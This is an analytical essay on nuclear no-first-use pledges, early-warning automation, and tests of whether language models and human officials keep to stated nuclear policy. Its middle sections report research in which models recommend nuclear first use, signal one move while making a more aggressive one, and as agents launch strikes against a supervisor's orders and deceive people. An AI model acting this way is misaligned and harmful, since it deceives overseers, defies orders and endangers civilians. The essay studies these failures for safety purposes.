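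A 1985 document supports Danilevich's account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, head of the Communist Party's department for military industry, complained that officials were neglecting a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which he would hardly have done if one had been running. He wanted Moscow to tell the adversary about the system, which *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on Podvig's blog, compares to the film. Podvig concludes that the idea never had enough support and that the system never operated in an automatic mode. It is still unknown how much freedom the officers at the reserve post had.

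The documented version is the closest real example of a coded retaliation rule. Its conditions had to be met before a launch but did not compel one, so Schneider's monitor could enforce a rule of this kind. The officers in the bunker would still have decided whether the Soviet Union retaliated.

Because the rule required an explosion, a false missile warning could not have satisfied it. But a single accident might have met every condition except the preliminary command. If a Soviet warhead had gone off near Moscow, it could have both produced the seismic and radiation signals and cut contact with the leadership, so those two conditions would not have been independent.

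### Launching on warning under a no-first-use pledge

A country that renounces first use has to expect that it may be hit first, so it has a strong reason to want early warning. If it waits for the explosions before retaliating, it may lose most of the missiles it needs. Launching on warning avoids that loss but risks acting on a false report.

Even when a missile warning is accurate, radars and infrared satellites cannot reliably show whether the warhead is nuclear. A government that launched nuclear weapons before impact could therefore be responding to a conventional attack, in which case it would have broken its no-first-use pledge even though no equipment had failed.

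Russia no longer has a no-first-use pledge, and its published doctrine openly allows nuclear use in response to a report of an attack. Since 2020 the conditions for nuclear use have included "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" against Russia or its allies. Podvig thinks the wording may be there partly to make an attacker less certain, since Russia's geography still gives its leaders very little time to act on a warning.

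China is the hard case because it has both an unconditional no-first-use pledge and a rapidly improving warning system. The US Department of Defense said in December 2025 that China was making progress towards an "early warning counterstrike", a form of launch on warning. China's satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within about 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes (Erickson, 2025). If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, that leaves about 26 minutes to assess the alert, decide and launch.

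Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) reports that the Pentagon also believes China has put missiles into more than 100 silos and that they are "very likely intended to support" this posture. China's white paper acknowledges work on early warning, but the Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* notes that this does not confirm the Pentagon's claim.

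Beijing denies any change. In June 2026 a defence ministry spokesperson repeated the no-first-use pledge and said that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires, according to China Military Online's *China's nuclear policy stable, consistent predictable* (2026).

Outside analysts read the evidence differently. Gorgoń (2026) argues in *Launch on warning* that China's sensors and chain of command reveal more about a shift in doctrine than its growing number of warheads does. Zhang (2026) draws on Chinese sources in *China's Nuclear Buildup* and sees more continuity, with the size and shape of the force depending on whom the leaders see as the main adversary. The Center for Global Security Research says China may have abandoned no first use, but that this is not necessarily the most likely explanation.

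There is therefore good evidence that China is acquiring the ability to launch on warning, but much weaker evidence that it has decided to do so. The Soviet Union built warning radars and satellites and kept missiles ready in silos, yet Podvig finds that it still planned to wait for explosions before launching. China could likewise use its satellites to alert its forces and protect its leaders while it waited.

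Waiting for an explosion before launching would require forces that can survive an attack. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union spent heavily on hardening its missiles so that it could launch them even after nuclear weapons had hit neighbouring silos. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A government that considers this level of retaliation enough has little need to launch on warning, and would lose much less from a lock that blocked launch until an explosion.

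### How much better sensing could help

Supporters of AI in early warning have a reasonable case, because most alarms in the record were the kinds of error that software might catch. Agahi gives several examples of such software. In 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing a system for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to determine whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of earlier launches, or look for odd patterns in the data that suggest a faulty sensor.

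In the invented example, cutting one sensor's false alarms to a tenth would raise the chance that an alarm is real from 9% to about 50%, and cutting them to a hundredth would raise it to 91%. That would be a very large improvement for a country that relies on a single kind of sensor.

Using AI to make each sensor ten times less prone to false alarms would barely help the system with two sensors and a shared fault. An alarm would still be real only about half the time, because the fault causes nearly all the remaining false alarms. Making the fault ten times rarer would raise the figure to 91%. Software that finds broken equipment may therefore be more useful than software that recognises missiles.

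AI could also create a new fault that affects data from different kinds of sensor at once. Chinese experts are interested in fusing such data and are optimistic that AI can tell real alarms from false ones. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* warns that this could undermine checking one kind of sensor against another. If one model merges radar and satellite data into a single verdict, an error in the model affects how both are read. Someone who saw only that verdict would have no way to notice the kind of disagreement between sensors and display that officers could see in 1980.

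A safer design would run separate software on each stream of data and show the results side by side. A lock could then open only if both programs reported an attack, and a third program could look for faults but not open the lock. The programs would need different training data as well as different sensors, since two models trained on the same recordings might make the same mistake.

Testing would remain difficult. Engineers have many recordings of missile tests, space launches and false detections, but none of a large nuclear attack. They can measure how often a program raises a false alarm in peacetime, but they would have to rely on simulations to estimate how often it would miss a real attack, or how it would behave once an enemy had begun destroying sensors.

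## Do language models keep to a stated policy?

A government can break its no-first-use pledge even without a false alarm, if its leader is losing a conventional war and has a list of options that includes a nuclear strike. If a language model helps write that list, whether the government keeps its pledge depends partly on whether the model follows the policy.

No published experiment appears to have given a model a written no-first-use doctrine and tested whether the model keeps to it under pressure. The closest experiments examine what models recommend when given no doctrine, or how well they follow written rules on other subjects. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the results apply to the versions tested rather than to what an armed force could buy today.

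### Advice without a doctrine

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. The researchers told the copies that their choices would have real-world consequences. They ran the simulation ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations.

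GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in 0.13% to 0.21% of their actions, depending on the starting situation. In one run, GPT-3.5 launched a full nuclear attack on a rival because the rival had acquired nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear attacks for about 7% of its actions.

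All five models are long obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 still matters because it suggests that a model's nuclear restraint comes largely from that training. Rivera and colleagues warn that others can apparently undo the training quite easily, which is relevant to any armed force that wants a customised model.

More recent work uses real countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, has 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far to escalate in a crisis. In those 76, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The researchers put different nuclear-armed states into the same situation, asked eight models for advice, and repeated every question five times with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

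The eight models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which now have successors. The table shows how often the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons, with the lowest and highest rates for a single model in each case.

| State the model advised | No-first-use pledge | All models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | 9.6% | 5.5% | 12.6% |
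| India | Yes, with exceptions | 11.2% | 6.0% | 16.3% |
| Israel | No | 11.2% | 7.1% | 18.0% |
| China | Yes | 12.3% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
| United Kingdom | No | 13.8% | 8.5% | 22.4% |
| France | No | 16.8% | 9.0% | 26.6% |
| Russia | No | 16.9% | 10.8% | 28.1% |
| Pakistan | No | 19.9% | 8.9% | 34.6% |
| North Korea | No | 31.1% | 13.8% | 55.0% |

Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options more often for China and for India, which have both pledged no first use, than for the United States, which never has. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception in both cases. If the models were following declared policy, one might expect China and India to have the lowest rates in the table. Their rates are lower than those for Britain, France, Russia and Pakistan, so the pledges may have had some influence. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of a pledge from that of everything else a model has learned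 about the country. The choice of model also mattered more than the pledge did. For China, the highest rate among the models was three times the lowest.

These figures do not measure compliance with no first use, because most of the nuclear choices were threats. Each model chose actual nuclear use in less than 2% of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. A threat to retaliate is consistent with the pledge, and although a threat to strike first contradicts it, a state that only makes the threat has not used a nuclear weapon.

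The instructions described the model as an adviser on nuclear decision-making and told it to pick one option. They did not supply a doctrine or tell the model to follow one. A model that recommended a nuclear threat for China may therefore have given bad advice, but it did not disobey its instructions.

Some models brought up China's no-first-use pledge unprompted. In a side check, Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions and read the 136 answers closely. A quarter of the answers for China cited the pledge. The sample was very small, with 17 questions put to eight models, so if China appeared in only one or two questions, that quarter would be two or four answers. A model could also cite the pledge without following it, for example by mentioning it and then arguing for an exception.

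The published data would allow a better measure. Researchers could pick out every scenario in which nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon, separate threats from use, and count only the answers that would break China's pledge. In one such scenario, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a state's nuclear arsenal, and one option is explicitly a "nuclear first strike". When the United States was the victim and China the attacker, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended threatening nuclear force and called a first strike disproportionate. With China as the victim, the scenario would match a case that Chinese strategists have argued about for two decades. This measure would still show only what the models do when they are not told to follow a policy.

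### Announcing one move and making another

A doctrine is a statement about future conduct, so it matters whether a model's actions match its statements. *AI Arms and Influence* measured this in 21 simulated crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all since superseded. Each model played the leader of a nuclear superpower. On every turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ, from a ladder of 30 options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

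Signals and moves matched about 70% of the time, but only 50% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4's moves matched its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but only 27% of the time in the middle of the ladder, where tactical nuclear strikes begin. There, 70% of its moves were more aggressive than it had announced, as were 60% at the top of the ladder. An opponent who trusted its signals because they had been reliable at low levels would usually have underestimated its nuclear moves.

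The rules permitted bluffing and nobody had told the models to act as they had signalled, so the mismatch between their signals and actions was not disobedience. But it undermines one easy way of checking a model, which is to ask whether it would respect a no-first-use pledge. The answer would be a signal, and signals in these games were least reliable where a nuclear pledge would apply. A useful test has to be based on what the model recommends or does.

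GPT-5.2 came close to making a pledge when it wrote that "I will not initiate a nuclear spiral when conventional responses remain available". It broadly kept to this in games with no deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons or going further in only 17% of them. In games with a deadline, it did so every time. These counts include retaliation as well as first use, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, which may explain part of the change. The difference is still large, and the condition in GPT-5.2's statement may help explain it, because a leader who is about to lose can always decide that conventional responses are no longer available.

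The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.2 ever chose all-out nuclear war. Several footnotes say it did, but the main text attributes both cases to a feature that simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one. The main text is more convincing because it specifies that GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. GPT-5.2 had publicly signalled that campaign on the same turn, so its choice matched its signal, and the simulated accident caused the mismatch between signal and outcome. Scoring fidelity from outcomes alone would wrongly attribute that mismatch to the model.

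The games also provide some evidence that a model can keep to a limit. Claude Sonnet 4 never reached all-out nuclear war, although nobody had forbidden it. But this limit was much looser than no first use, since Claude used at least tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games.

### Small changes and different advice

An adviser who keeps to a policy should answer the same question the same way each time. In the benchmark, models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation question only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figure was 42%.

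Suppose a model recommends a nuclear option in 10% of its answers to a certain question. An officer who asks once will probably not get that recommendation. If five officers in different offices each ask once, there is a 41% chance that at least one will get it. That officer may not know that others received different advice.

A model can answer consistently and still choose to use nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs for 72% of escalation questions. It also chose actual nuclear use more often than any other model, in 1.9% of its answers.

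Jensen and colleagues also added a little pressure to some scenarios, with one sentence stating that the country's survival was at stake and another raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. Together, these sentences raised the rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM-4.7, a Chinese model. The other five models did not change significantly. A sentence about a tactical strike had a significant effect only on DeepSeek-V3.2. These results are mildly encouraging, but two sentences are much less pressure than a staff would feel, or put into its questions, during a losing war.

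The language a model works in can matter more. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta over a resource. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons, which it has already armed, and Beta cannot retaliate. The models read nine rounds of invented history and chose Alpha's move for the final round. Touchent told them that their leadership expected them to win, but did not mention civilians or morality and gave them no doctrine to follow. Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike.

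A launch here would be first use against a country without nuclear weapons, which the Chinese and Indian doctrines both forbid. When Alpha was already winning and had no need to strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched in 13% of the Japanese runs, 53% of the English ones, and all of the French and Portuguese ones. GPT-5.2 and four other models launched in most runs in every language. Each figure comes from 30 runs.

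Claude Sonnet 4.6's restraint in Japanese almost disappeared when Alpha was losing and only a strike could save it, which is exactly the situation in which a no-first-use pledge has to hold. The model launched in 90% of the Japanese runs and 97% of the English runs. Claude Opus 4.6 showed more restraint in Japanese, launching in 43% of runs, compared with 90% in English.

To find out why language mattered, Touchent reran the scenario in which Alpha was winning, telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 which language to reason in. With an English prompt, the model launched in 93% of runs when it reasoned in English and 37% when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the figures were 80% and 7%. The language of the reasoning had a larger effect than the language of the prompt. One possible explanation is that the model used moral terms more often when it reasoned in Japanese. In the original English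 runs of this scenario, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used such terms and 11 of the 17 where it did not. This does not prove that the moral terms caused the restraint, because the model produces its reasoning and its decision together.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs before Touchent added an instruction to write all its analysis in English, and in 93% afterwards. This is the most worrying result for an engineer, because the instruction has nothing to do with nuclear policy and a programmer could easily add something like it to a planning system to keep the records readable. Chinese staff would presumably work in Chinese, which Touchent did not test.

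GPT-5.2 launched in every English run of this game but chose nuclear use in less than 0.01% of its escalation answers in the benchmark. In the game, it had instructions to win and faced no risk of retaliation. The benchmark described crises between real nuclear powers. No single figure describes how willing GPT-5.2 is to use nuclear weapons, so a government could not look one up before buying a model. It would have to test the complete system, with the instructions, documents and tools its staff would use, as Jensen and colleagues also recommend.

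### How well models follow written rules

None of these experiments included a nuclear doctrine in the model's instructions. Adding one might make the model's advice much more consistent, and tests with other written rules give some idea of how much.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Deployed*, ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models acting as autonomous agents. Some agents took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being prompted to, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that agents in this study launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The study dates from February 2025, so its models are well out of date.

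An order not to strike resembles a no-first-use pledge but is simpler, because the model does not have to decide whether a nuclear attack has already happened. A prompt that forbade every strike would therefore be an easier test than one containing China's pledge, and much easier than one containing India's.

The closest thing a language model has to a doctrine is the document in which its developer sets out how it should behave. OpenAI calls this document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls it a constitution. Both contain hard constraints, which are rules a model should never break. *BMMS* (2026) tested models against these rules. When tested on their own developers' documents, Anthropic's Claude Haiku violated a hard constraint in none of 88 trials, Claude Sonnet in 3 of 87, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, in 58 of 160.

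The same two Claude models did far worse on OpenAI's document, violating its hard constraints about 19% of the time. OpenAI's rules may be harder to keep, or the Claude models may have learned Anthropic's rules in training. GPT-4o's age accounts for only part of its poor result. In one comparison on OpenAI's document, GPT-4o violated 41.5% of the hard constraints, a later OpenAI model 31.7%, and the two Claude models 22.0% and 23.2%.

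A national doctrine would be more like the unfamiliar document than the familiar one, because developers are unlikely to have trained a model to treat India's nuclear policy as a rule for its own conduct. Even Claude Haiku's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model with a true violation rate of 3% would still complete 88 trials without a violation about 7% of the time.

A model can also fail because the rules are unclear. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined twelve models, using an AI judge to label their answers as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous under OpenAI's model spec. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the study found that such specs contain contradictions and unclear passages, and that even models trained on the same spec resolve them differently. Strong disagreement between models was a good sign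 that the spec itself had a problem.

Before trusting a model with any nuclear task, governments could give several models the text of a doctrine and a list of hard cases, then see where the answers differ. For China's no-first-use pledge, the answers would probably differ on what counts as "use". Officials could then settle that question themselves instead of leaving it to whichever model they had bought.

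Models sometimes break even rules that a simple program can check. One rule in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) forbids a certain letter, and 15 models broke it 5,267 times in total. These figures are counts, not rates. Of Claude 4.7 Opus's 146 failures, 72 were plain violations, and in another 46 it used the letter while restating the rule. In 50 of GPT-5.5's 58 failures, it objected that the task was not feasible and used the letter in its explanation. A nuclear briefing could fail a crude filter in the same way, by mentioning a first strike only to rule it out.

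Xiao and colleagues also found in their customer-service tests that written instructions help but are not enough, particularly with a weaker model. A written pledge would therefore probably make a model recommend nuclear first use less often, but there is no good reason to expect it to prevent such recommendations entirely.

### A test of a written pledge

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* states that no method currently exists to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use. An experiment could measure how much a written pledge changes a model's advice and how much of that change remains under pressure, but it could not rule out such decisions.

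Researchers would give each model the same crises with three different sets of instructions. The first would contain no doctrine, the second would mention the pledge as a fact about the country, and the third would order the model to follow it. If the model behaved the same under the second and third, the order would have had no more effect than the mention.

They should also swap the doctrines between countries. The model would advise China under its own pledge in some runs and under the American policy of considering nuclear use in extreme circumstances in others. It would also advise the United States under each policy. The model would be applying the doctrine if its advice followed the text, but relying on what it had learned about the country in training if its advice followed the country's name, as may have happened in the benchmark.

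The crises have to include some in which the pledge permits nuclear use. Otherwise a model that refused every request would get a perfect score, even though it would be useless to a state that relies on retaliation. The table lists five cases under a pledge worded like China's.

| Case | Advice that keeps to the pledge | Failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional invasion is about to take the capital | No nuclear strike | Recommends first use to save the state |
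| Conventional missiles destroy half the nuclear force | No nuclear strike | Redefines the attack as nuclear |
| An enemy nuclear weapon explodes on home soil | Nuclear retaliation stays on the list | Refuses to discuss it |
| Sensors report missiles, but nothing has exploded | Points out that the pledge is unclear and leaves the decision to people | Picks one reading without saying so |
| One of the state's own warheads explodes by accident | No nuclear strike | Treats the explosion as an attack |

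The researchers would then put the model under pressure to break the pledge. They could set a deadline, an obvious choice given how GPT-5.2 behaved with one. They could also have an adviser argue over several turns that the pledge was never meant for a case like this, or have a general order the model to add a first strike to the list. They would have to decide beforehand who may suspend the pledge and how the model would recognise a genuine order to do so. Otherwise, they could not say whether obeying the general was a failure.

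To measure how much of a doctrine's effect survives each kind of pressure, researchers need to test the model under that pressure both with and without the doctrine. Suppose a written pledge cuts first-use recommendations from 4% to 1% in a calm briefing, and from 12% to 9% when the country is losing. Both are falls of three percentage points, but the pledge removes three-quarters of the recommendations in the calm briefing and only a quarter when the country is losing. Researchers couldn't make this comparison without the 12% figure, which comes from runs without the pledge.

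The model should produce a list of options and a written briefing, as a planning staff would want, and not only choose a letter from a multiple-choice list. People who do not know which instructions the model received should score both. They would check whether the list includes a first strike, whether the briefing argues for one, and whether it makes clear that a first strike would break the pledge. Some runs should look like a game and others like real work, since the board-game framing may explain much of Touchent's results. The tests should include the staff's working language.

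The number of runs matters because failures may be rare. When a test finds no failures in *n* independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Each of Touchent's figures comes from 30 runs, and 30 runs without a failure would put the upper limit at about 10%. A thousand would lower it to about 0.3%. Running 50 versions of each case 20 times each would be better than running one version 1,000 times, because a model might handle one wording perfectly and fail on another. However, runs of the same version resemble one another, so the real limit would be somewhat higher than 0.3%.

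The test would be manageable in size. Five cases, three sets of instructions, two countries and five levels of pressure make 150 combinations. At 1,000 runs each, that is 150,000 answers for one model, or about 40% of what Jensen and colleagues collected for eight. Swapping the doctrines and adding languages would increase the total. Officials and officers could answer a small selection of the same cases to provide the human baseline that the benchmark lacks. The results would apply only to one version of a model with one set of instructions, so a government would have to repeat the test whenever either changed.

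## Do human leaders and officers keep to stated policy?

Nobody has published such a test of officials either, so the human baseline has to come from wars, near-accidents and experiments designed to answer other questions.

Several governments have fought wars while a no-first-use pledge was in force. China fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969 and invaded Vietnam in 1979. Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan for more than six years after Moscow made its pledge in 1982. India fought Pakistan in 1999, a year after announcing its pledge, and again in May 2025. None of these governments faced a defeat that threatened the state, so the wars were only a light test of the pledges.

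For a person, "keeping to policy" can mean following the public pledge, the operating procedure or the latest order. These agree in quiet times, but in a crisis an officer may have to depart from the procedure to honour the pledge, or may break the pledge by obeying an order.

### Four officers under pressure

Soon after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the system's command centre, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that he did not trust the new system, and that the ground radars had detected nothing. He also admitted he had not been sure. The satellites had picked up sunlight on high clouds.

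The Soviet no-first-use pledge was then 15 months old. In the usual account, procedure required Petrov to pass on the system's warning and leave the judgement to others, as a program following the procedure would have done. By departing from procedure, he made it less likely that his government would break its pledge by launching on a false report.

It is less certain how far Petrov departed from protocol and how much depended on him. *15 minutes to save the world* (Borger, 2021) repeats the popular version, in which he went against protocol and averted Armageddon. In other versions, the computers sent the alert up the chain automatically and Petrov added his opinion that it was wrong, which was arguably his job. Russia's mission to the UN said in 2006 that one man could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because Moscow would have wanted confirmation from other sources. Podvig's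 finding that Soviet leaders planned to wait for explosions supports this. Petrov probably stopped a false report at an early stage, when several safeguards still remained.

The Soviet submarine B-59 may have come closer to nuclear use. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make it surface. Their crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on the submarine, recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might already have started and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. After talking to Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, and to the political officer, Savitsky surfaced instead.

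Some veterans of the mission doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov said the dangerous moment came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew over firing their guns and Savitsky took this for an attack. Accounts also conflict on who could authorise the torpedo. In many popular versions, three officers had to agree. Written instructions apparently required an order from Moscow, but some captains remembered getting looser spoken advice before they sailed.

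The Soviet Union had made no no-first-use pledge in 1962, so these men were not bound by one. Firing the torpedo would still have been nuclear first use, and a lock that required evidence of a nuclear explosion would have prevented it whatever Savitsky believed. The lock would probably also have disabled the torpedo in a real nuclear war, because no such evidence could have reached a submerged submarine.

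In 1973, Harold Hering, a US Air Force major and Vietnam veteran training to become a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. Crews could check that an order was authentic but were not told the reasons for it. The Air Force decided that Hering did not need to know, took him off the course and eventually forced him out of the service.

Hering had not refused any order. His superiors evidently wanted launch officers who would obey without an answer, and they had a reason, since an enemy might doubt a deterrent whose crews wanted explanations. But an officer who can verify only the codes can't tell a first strike from retaliation any better than a code lock can. Armed forces that remove people like Hering should also expect to have fewer people like Petrov in their launch crews.

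When the *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, the ship's crew had misread accurate sensor data. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that fighters also used. The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft that was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that an F-14 fighter was descending towards them. He fired about seven minutes after the airliner had taken off.

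The Navy's investigators blamed stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and interpreted the data to fit. Some later analysts partly blamed the software, which had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to a different aircraft. Rogers may therefore have received an answer about the wrong plane. David Carlson, who commanded a frigate nearby, tracked the airliner too and judged that it was no threat.

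Rogers had sent radio warnings and obtained permission to fire, and the Navy concluded that he had acted reasonably given what he was told. He followed procedure but killed civilians whom American policy was meant to spare. A leader who expects a nuclear attack could misread a correct display in the same way and break a no-first-use pledge without intending to.

Cases of restraint like Petrov's are a selected sample, because if Petrov or Savitsky had acted differently, a nuclear war might have left few historians to study the case. Even without that selection, one good decision is weak evidence of how officers generally behave. If only one officer in ten would have called the alarm false, there would still have been a 10% chance that such an officer was on duty that night. No one counts the officers who passed on a false report that someone else caught, which happened more than once in the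 alarms of 1979 and 1980.

### What Americans say they would support

Experiments avoid the selection problem by putting many people in the same situation. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill another 20,000 American soldiers. In the scenario, a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would end the war sooner. About 56% approved of the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% if it would kill two million, according to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*. In both cases, around 59% would have backed a president who ordered it.

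In another version, the United States could end the war by letting Iran's supreme leader stay on as a spiritual leader. According to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, more than 40% of respondents still preferred to kill 100,000 Iranians.

The Chinese and Indian doctrines would both rule out such a strike, but the scenario included no pledge for respondents to break. The result is more relevant to what would happen to a leader who broke a pledge. Stanford FSI's *U.S. public opinion on nuclear war* quotes Sagan and Valentino's conclusion that the public is "unlikely to be a serious constraint" on a president considering nuclear use.

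*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), by the psychologist Paul Slovic and four colleagues, shows how much support for a strike that kills civilians depends on how many American soldiers would otherwise die. In autumn 2024, the researchers gave 2,957 American adults versions of the same war that differed in the number of American soldiers who would die if it continued. When the scenario mentioned no American military deaths, 13.8% preferred the strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. This rose above 20% when 100 soldiers would die, and to 50% when 40,000 would. Support for the strike that would kill two million rose from 14.8% to 35.9%.

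About 70% of choices were to continue the ground war, so these respondents were less willing to use nuclear weapons than the 2017 respondents. But their restraint weakened as losses in the war grew, and a no-first-use pledge is a promise to accept those losses. Researchers could measure the pledge's effect by telling half of the respondents that their country had made one. If support for a strike rose just as steeply with losses in that half, the pledge would have done nothing to slow the rise.

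The answers also depended on who was choosing. Slovic's team scored people on eight attitudes that it linked to a wish to punish, including support for the death penalty and agreement that some people deserve to suffer. Those with high scores were almost five times as likely to want the strike as those with low scores. Among Republicans, 43.5% favoured the smaller strike, compared with 20.6% of Democrats, but among the most punitive respondents the figure was 47% in both parties. The leader who inherits a pledge may have a very different temperament from the one who made it.

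### How the list of options changes the choice

The respondents in Slovic's study then chose a second time, from a list with both strikes and the ground war. Among those who, of the two strikes, had first seen only the one that would kill two million, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%. Of them, 169 switched from the ground war to the smaller strike, which one described as "kind of like a bargain".

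In the published results, support grew when the researchers added a milder strike, which some people could accept although they had rejected the larger one. For people who had first seen the smaller strike, adding the larger one as a decoy changed total support only from 31.6% to 32.2%. This points to a different cause from the one Scientific American suggested before publication, when it compared the effect to a cinema selling medium popcorn to make the large look like good value.

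This matters for the American plan to offer presidents more options for limited nuclear strikes. If leaders respond as these members of the public did, some who would refuse to destroy a city might agree to a smaller strike, though either would breach a no-first-use pledge. Supporters of limited options could answer that an enemy is more likely to believe a threat that a president might carry out. Both could be true, since a president who was more willing to order a limited strike would be more believable when threatening one and also more likely to break the pledge.

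In a survey experiment by Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, people were more likely to hold back from a nuclear strike when "don't launch" was listed among their options. Most of the people who changed their choice would otherwise have picked the strike with the fewest deaths. Participants who were shown only strikes could have refused them all, but apparently this did not occur to many of them. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente propose listing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strikes and in the same format. A government with a pledge such as no first use could do this immediately, without changing any software.

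### What senior officials did in wargames

Leaders and officers who have played through nuclear crises in wargames seem to be more careful than the public. Reid Pauly collected the records of 26 American political-military wargames from 1958 to 1972 in which senior officials and officers took part. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, notes that these players were much more cautious than students who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s.

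Pauly also looked at the reasons the players gave for holding back. Fear of retaliation or escalation came up in 12 games, doubts about whether nuclear weapons would be useful in nine, damage to the country's reputation in eight, ethical objections in three, and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Concern for reputation would probably be stronger in a government that had pledged no first use, because it would be breaking a public promise. But the most common reasons were about consequences, and they would be weaker against an enemy that could not retaliate or in a war that seemed lost without nuclear weapons.

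Ludvik accepts the main finding but considers about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable. He also points out that restraint means little unless one knows how tempting the scenario was. The record describes one game only as a "Poland crisis", which might have been a war between the alliances or a Soviet intervention that NATO merely watched. But the designers of another game tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe as possible, and the players still saw no use for them.

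Players' restraint depends on how a game is run as well as on who plays it. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), John Emery describes rival nuclear games run by mathematicians and social scientists at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Players in the mathematicians' game were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while those in the social scientists' game held back. The main difference was that the social scientists had made their game realistic enough to engage the players' emotions. This suggests that emotion can support restraint, although Slovic's respondents wanted nuclear strikes partly out of concern for their own soldiers.

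More recent experimental wargames have tested whether cyberattacks on nuclear command systems lead players to use nuclear weapons. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to strike first, but they were more inclined to delegate or automate launch authority. Players who were confident that they could disable the enemy's systems attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Neither behavior directly breaks a pledge, but delegation and automation move the decision away from the leader who made the pledge, and attacks on nuclear forces give the enemy reason to fear for its own weapons.

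### A president with fifteen minutes

Most of these games gave players time to talk, which a president facing a missile warning might not have. Weiner and Moritz Kütt, a researcher at the University of Hamburg, simulated such a warning in virtual reality. From September to December 2021 they tested Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's programme on science and global security (SGS).

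Each participant plays the president. Borger, who tried the simulation for The Guardian, heard that sensors had detected 299 Russian missiles, probably aimed at American missile silos, and that about two million Americans would die. A siren was sounding and several people were talking at once. A general told him that the United States would lose all its land-based missiles if he did not decide before a clock reached zero. The three written options would kill between five million and 45 million people.

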